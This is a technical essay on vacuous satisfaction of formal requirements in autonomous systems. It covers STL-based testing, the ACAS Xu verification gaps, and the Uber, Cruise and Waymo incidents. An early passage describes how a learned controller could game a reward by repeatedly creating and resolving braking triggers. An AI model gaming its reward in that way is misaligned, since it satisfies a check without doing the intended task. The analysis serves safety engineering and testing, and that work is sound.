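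An engineer might therefore stop rewarding vacuous satisfaction. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) scores each traffic rule as 1 if the car obeys it, −1 if it breaks it and 0 if the rule doesn't apply, and averages only over the rules that apply. Training raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. The training program compares several possible actions in the same recorded scene, so the car can't raise its score by choosing scenes where a rule doesn't apply or is easy to obey.

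The same scoring could create the opposite incentive in a simulation where the car's actions determine what happens next. If every correct response to a small gap earned a point, a controller could earn more points by repeatedly closing in on the vehicle ahead and braking. It would satisfy the braking rule every time, with a conditional vacuity of 0.

### When avoiding the trigger is the right behaviour

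A braking controller that never lets the gap fall below 20 m may be doing what the engineers hoped for, since good drivers keep their distance. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a delivery drone that must visit a safety checkpoint if it flies over a playground. A route that avoids the playground has an expected value of just under 120, and one that visits the checkpoint has an expected value of less than 40. The route that avoids the playground satisfies the obligation vacuously, because the drone never flies over the playground, and it seems unobjectionable.

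Bacchiani advises engineers to choose the less vacuous of two equally successful controllers, or to retrain a controller to be less vacuous. This makes sense in FrozenLake, where crossing the act square carries no penalty. For cars, the same advice could favour a controller that follows too closely. Müller and colleagues have a better rule for ships, that a controller should neither persistently avoid encounters nor deliberately induce them. Bacchiani also suggests adding tests that force the trigger, which would not change the controller's good behaviour.

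Those tests are necessary because a controller can't always avoid the trigger. A car that keeps 60 m from the vehicle ahead still has to brake when another car cuts in at 12 m. If the controller avoided small gaps throughout training, it was rarely trained on them, so its response may be poor as well as untested.

The right next step depends on why the trigger never occurred:

| Cause | Evidence | Next step |
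|---|---|---|
| The tests were too weak | Harsher inputs trigger the rule with the same controller | Add those inputs to the campaign |
| The controller avoids the trigger | No inputs found trigger the rule with this controller, but they do with another | Create the triggering situation directly |
| The environment prevents the trigger | No combination of inputs and controller found triggers the rule | Check the simulator and the formula, and record the assumption |

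For the braking rule, engineers can tell the last two causes apart by holding the brake signal at zero, as described earlier, and repeating the search. A failed search doesn't prove that no violation exists, because a better optimizer might have found one.

To test a controller that keeps its distance, engineers can have a vehicle cut in during the run. This is usually better than starting the simulation with a 12 m gap, because an artificial start may put a recurrent network's memory in a state that never occurs in traffic. The manoeuvre should leave enough room to stop, or every controller will fail the test.

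The environmental floor can be high even when a controller can trigger the rule, because Bacchiani computes the floor only over controllers that satisfy the formula with a high enough probability. If triggering a rule always leads to a violation, as with the misprinted gear rule, every successful run avoids the trigger and the floor is 1. The formula is then at fault, so engineers should check separately whether any controller can trigger the rule.

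## Cases in which requirements passed and the intended behaviour failed

Bacchiani's gridworld controllers satisfied a formula without showing what they would do when one of its rules applied. Similar gaps appear in a prototype aircraft system and in cars on public roads. Their software met the requirements engineers had checked, or followed the rules they had written, but still caused a collision or broke the law. None of these cases was a straightforward STL campaign. The evidence for the aircraft system is a set of mathematical proofs. The evidence for the cars comes mainly from official accident and recall documents, which describe design rules in words, so any STL formula for them is only an illustration.

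### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Once a second it gives one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), a strong left or right turn (3° per second), or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The designers worked out the advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total.

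The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. The network receives the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a solver, which looked for inputs that violate them.

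| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear" | 42 | Held for all |
| 4. If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the advisory is not "clear" | 42 | Held for all |
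| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear" | 1 | Held |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | Violated |
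| 9. If the intruder is near, the advisory is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Held |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear" | 1 | Held |

Six properties held for every network checked. Katz and colleagues attributed the violations of property 2 to the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and reported that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, and retraining was supposed to fix it.

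All ten properties describe a single output of a single network, but staying clear of the intruder depends on a long series of outputs and on how the aircraft moves between them. Katz and colleagues recognized this and suggested that future work verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and aircraft together as a closed loop. They assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, aircraft that obey each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They counted a run as a collision if the aircraft came within 500 ft of each other horizontally at the same altitude; the aviation term for this is a near mid-air collision.

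Their method starts from the collision and works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the ones for which a network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
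4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active. The second outcome gives a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
5. Replay that start with the original networks and no rounding, to check that the collision is real.

The rounding makes the number of network evaluations finite, so the method does not have to analyse a network's internals. It usually found a real collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran published four of these collisions in detail. The last column of the table is calculated from the published starting positions and speeds.

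| Run | Own speed | Intruder's speed | Distance at the collision | Closest approach if neither had turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft | about 490 ft |
| B | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft | about 4,300 ft |
| C | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 499 ft | about 4,700 ft |
| D | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 471 ft | about 75 ft |

In runs A and D, the aircraft were already on course to pass within 500 ft of each other, and the system failed to prevent it. In runs B and C, the system caused the collision. The intruder in run B came from behind and would have passed at a safe distance, but the networks advised 47 weak right turns in a row, which took the aircraft back into the intruder's path. The bias towards repeating an advisory may have contributed, although neither paper tested this. In run C, the aircraft started at different altitudes and would have been about 56,000 ft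 apart when their altitudes matched if they had flown straight.

Seconds before the collision in run D, the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory jumped from "weak left" to "strong right" at that moment, and Bak and Tran think this probably led to the collision.

Safety could be proved only under narrower conditions. With rounded inputs, the system never allows a collision if the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes and does not cover the original networks without rounding.

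### Why the proofs did not add up to safe flight

The collisions do not contradict the proofs. A comparison of the four published runs with the formal definitions of the ten properties shows that no run ever met the conditions of any of them:

- Properties 1 to 4 apply only at an own speed of at least 980 ft/s, and the fastest of the four aircraft flew at 964 ft/s.
- Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 apply only if the two headings are within 0.6° of exactly opposite, which never happened.
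- Properties 7 and 8 concern networks that none of the four runs used.

All four runs therefore satisfied all ten properties vacuously, including the two that the networks violate elsewhere.

Some formal properties are narrower than their English wording suggests. The formal version of Property 6 covers less than 0.1% of possible headings, but the English version sounds as if it covers every distant intruder. In run B, the same network advised the first turn when the intruder was 54,500 ft away and almost directly behind. The formal property does not apply to that turn, although the English wording seems to forbid it. Extending the property to all headings would not be a good fix, because a slow aircraft sometimes has to start turning while a fast intruder is still far away.

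Even where a property applies, it may not require the right manoeuvre. Property 3 rules out "clear" when an intruder is approaching head-on, but it allows any of the four turns. What the engineers wanted from the whole system is closer to this formula, with $\rho$ for horizontal distance and $\tau$ for the time until the altitudes match:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\rho < 500 \,\land\, \tau = 0)$$

Random simulation could have found violations of this formula, but only with a large number of runs. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 runs. At that rate, 1,500 random simulations, the limit in the ARCH competition, would have a 1.7% chance of finding one. With different starting altitudes, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million runs.

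A common measure of such systems compares the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in run B.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the ACAS Xu proofs as a sign that the solver could verify real networks. That claim is fair, but the proofs are not evidence that the prototype avoids collisions.

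### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes several rules that the driving software followed:

- If the software changed its classification of an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path.
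- It did not assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk.
- When it detected an emergency, it held back planned braking for one second, to avoid extreme reactions to false alarms.
- It braked at no more than 7 m/s² and changed its braking by no more than 5 m/s³. If this could not prevent a collision, it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, but did not brake at the limit just to soften the impact.

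In an emergency beyond these limits, the design relied on the human operator to take over.

The vehicle detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, while travelling at 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
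| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Not moving, partly in the vehicle's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing. Under the software's braking limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph, a distance it would cover in 2.1 s at that speed. When the software first placed her partly in the car's path, the car could no longer stop in time within those limits.

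According to the NTSB's final report, the software recognized that a collision was imminent 1.2 s before impact. A one-second pause from that point would leave 0.2 s to respond. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 s before impact, and the vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The NTSB concluded that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The loss of the pedestrian's earlier positions explains the wrong predictions better than the rule about pedestrians away from crosswalks does. That rule probably did not cause them directly, since the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. But a team that had required the car to handle people crossing midblock would have had a reason to test this situation and might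 have found the problem.

The vehicle reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, and its behaviour matched the rules. This is evidence that the software followed its design, but not that it had passed a test against a formal requirement. The design also relied on an attentive operator. The NTSB criticized Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for removing a second operator from the vehicle. Uber later changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions and to brake automatically to reduce the force of a collision.

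A similar failure occurred without a learned controller when an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its braking logic required a condition meant to show that the aircraft had landed, and the actual landing did not meet that condition in time. In both cases, the response depended on what the system detected, so a requirement beginning "when the system detects" could be satisfied even though the response came too late.

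### The 2023 Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car could not stop in time. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* describes how the car hit the pedestrian, then tried to pull over out of traffic, pulling the person forward, and stopped on top of them.

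After a collision, a Cruise car was supposed to perform a manoeuvre that minimized safety risks and other disruption as far as possible, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA quotes Cruise's description of the defect, in which the collision detection software could make the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

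The car carried out a manoeuvre that its designers had provided for, in a situation where it did harm. A formula for such a manoeuvre might require the car to come to rest outside the traffic lanes within $d$ seconds of a collision:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{collision} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}(\text{stopped} \land \text{out of lane})\big)$$

This formula uses being out of traffic as a stand-in for being safe. A car that drags someone to the kerb would pass, and a car that stays still in its lane would fail. It is not known whether Cruise tested anything like this formula, so the case is evidence of a badly chosen rule rather than a misleading test result.

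Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Fortune (2023) reported that the new software would keep them stationary in similar cases. The company estimated that such an event would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*. By the $3/n$ bound used earlier for clean runs, it would take 30 million event-free miles to show even that the rate is below one in 10 million miles.

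### Waymo cars and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and stay stopped until it stops doing so. Waymo's driverless cars stopped for school buses, but in autumn 2025 some of them drove on too early.

Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a second rule to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

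The second rule predated the behaviour, which appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Before that release, the rule had apparently not led cars to drive on in these encounters. If so, earlier tests with stopped school buses would have satisfied the rule vacuously and could not have shown that it conflicted with the duty to stay stopped.

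On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car passed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and then along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

Waymo fixed the software so that the duty to stay stopped took priority. According to the recall report, the fix went out to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November after "successful validation". The report also lists 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate is low partly because most of those miles involved no stopped school bus.

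*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, says that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. The 19 incidents recorded by the school district in Austin, Texas, cannot all have happened after the installation, because *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, already mentions 19 on 24 November 2025, a week after the installation ended.

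The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a later incident that had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The recall fix may have worked as intended, since nothing suggests that the car was trying to clear the way.

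St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. At the end of November 2026, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* recalls of all 4,488 driverless Waymo cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The failure to stay stopped resembles the school-bus fault but may have a different cause.

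The Waymo record comes closest to showing a requirement that was met in testing but not on the road, because the fix had passed the company's validation. Waymo does not state in its report what that validation covered.

### Which checks would have exposed the gaps

**ACAS Xu.** The logical checks would probably have found nothing wrong with the ten properties, which are sensible statements about single advisories. Inserting faults would have worked better, because engineers could have changed the advisories everywhere outside the properties' input ranges, for example by swapping left and right, without changing any of the ten results. Counting how often simulated flights met the properties' conditions would also have shown how little of the flying the properties covered. Neither check would have found a collision, which required a formula about distance over a whole flight and a strong search.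 Distance varies smoothly enough to guide an optimizer, so falsification might have needed far fewer runs than random simulation, but Bak and Tran did not try it.

**Tempe.** A simulation of this crash would have violated a formula about the true distance between the car and any person, but only if the input generator let people cross away from crosswalks and the simulator reproduced the changing classifications. A simulator that gives the driving software each object's true class would have hidden the fault. A rule that applies only when the software classifies an object as a pedestrian would also have hidden it, because the software never did so in the recorded sequence. An antecedent check would at least have shown that a run with a pedestrian in the road did not trigger the rule.

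In the Cruise case, a formula that forbids collisions would not have exposed the dragging. The first impact violates it, and a falsification campaign usually stops there, before the car starts to pull over. Even if the simulation continued, the score would stay negative whatever the car did next. Engineers needed a separate requirement for the time after a collision, such as that the car must never move while a person may be under it. They could then have started the search from a collision, as in vacuity-aware falsification, without waiting for an event that happens once in millions of miles. Coverage of the pull-over formula would have been misleading, because the run in which the car drags the person exercises the whole formula.

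**Waymo.** The two rules can be written with $s$ for a school bus with active signals, $i$ for the car's judgement that it is in the way, and $m$ for moving:

$$\mathbf{G}(s \rightarrow \neg m) \qquad\quad \mathbf{G}(i \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,m)$$

An ordinary consistency check passes this pair because a solver can find a trace in which the car is never in the way. The check for rt-inconsistency can also miss the conflict, since the bus might switch off its signals in time. An engineer has to add the situation in which the car's software determines that it is in the way and the signals stay on for longer than $d$. The solver then proves that no trace satisfies both requirements in that situation.

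Comparing software versions would have required less foresight. If Waymo had run the same school-bus scenarios before and after the August release and counted how often the second rule applied, the count should have jumped. Checking the first formula on the same scenarios would have shown cars driving on too early, as long as the simulated bus stayed long enough.

None of this would have caught the incident of 12 January if the simulated remote assistant always gave the right answer. The requirement was adequate, because the incident violates $\mathbf{G}(s \rightarrow \neg m)$, but the test inputs would have had to include human mistakes to reveal the violation.
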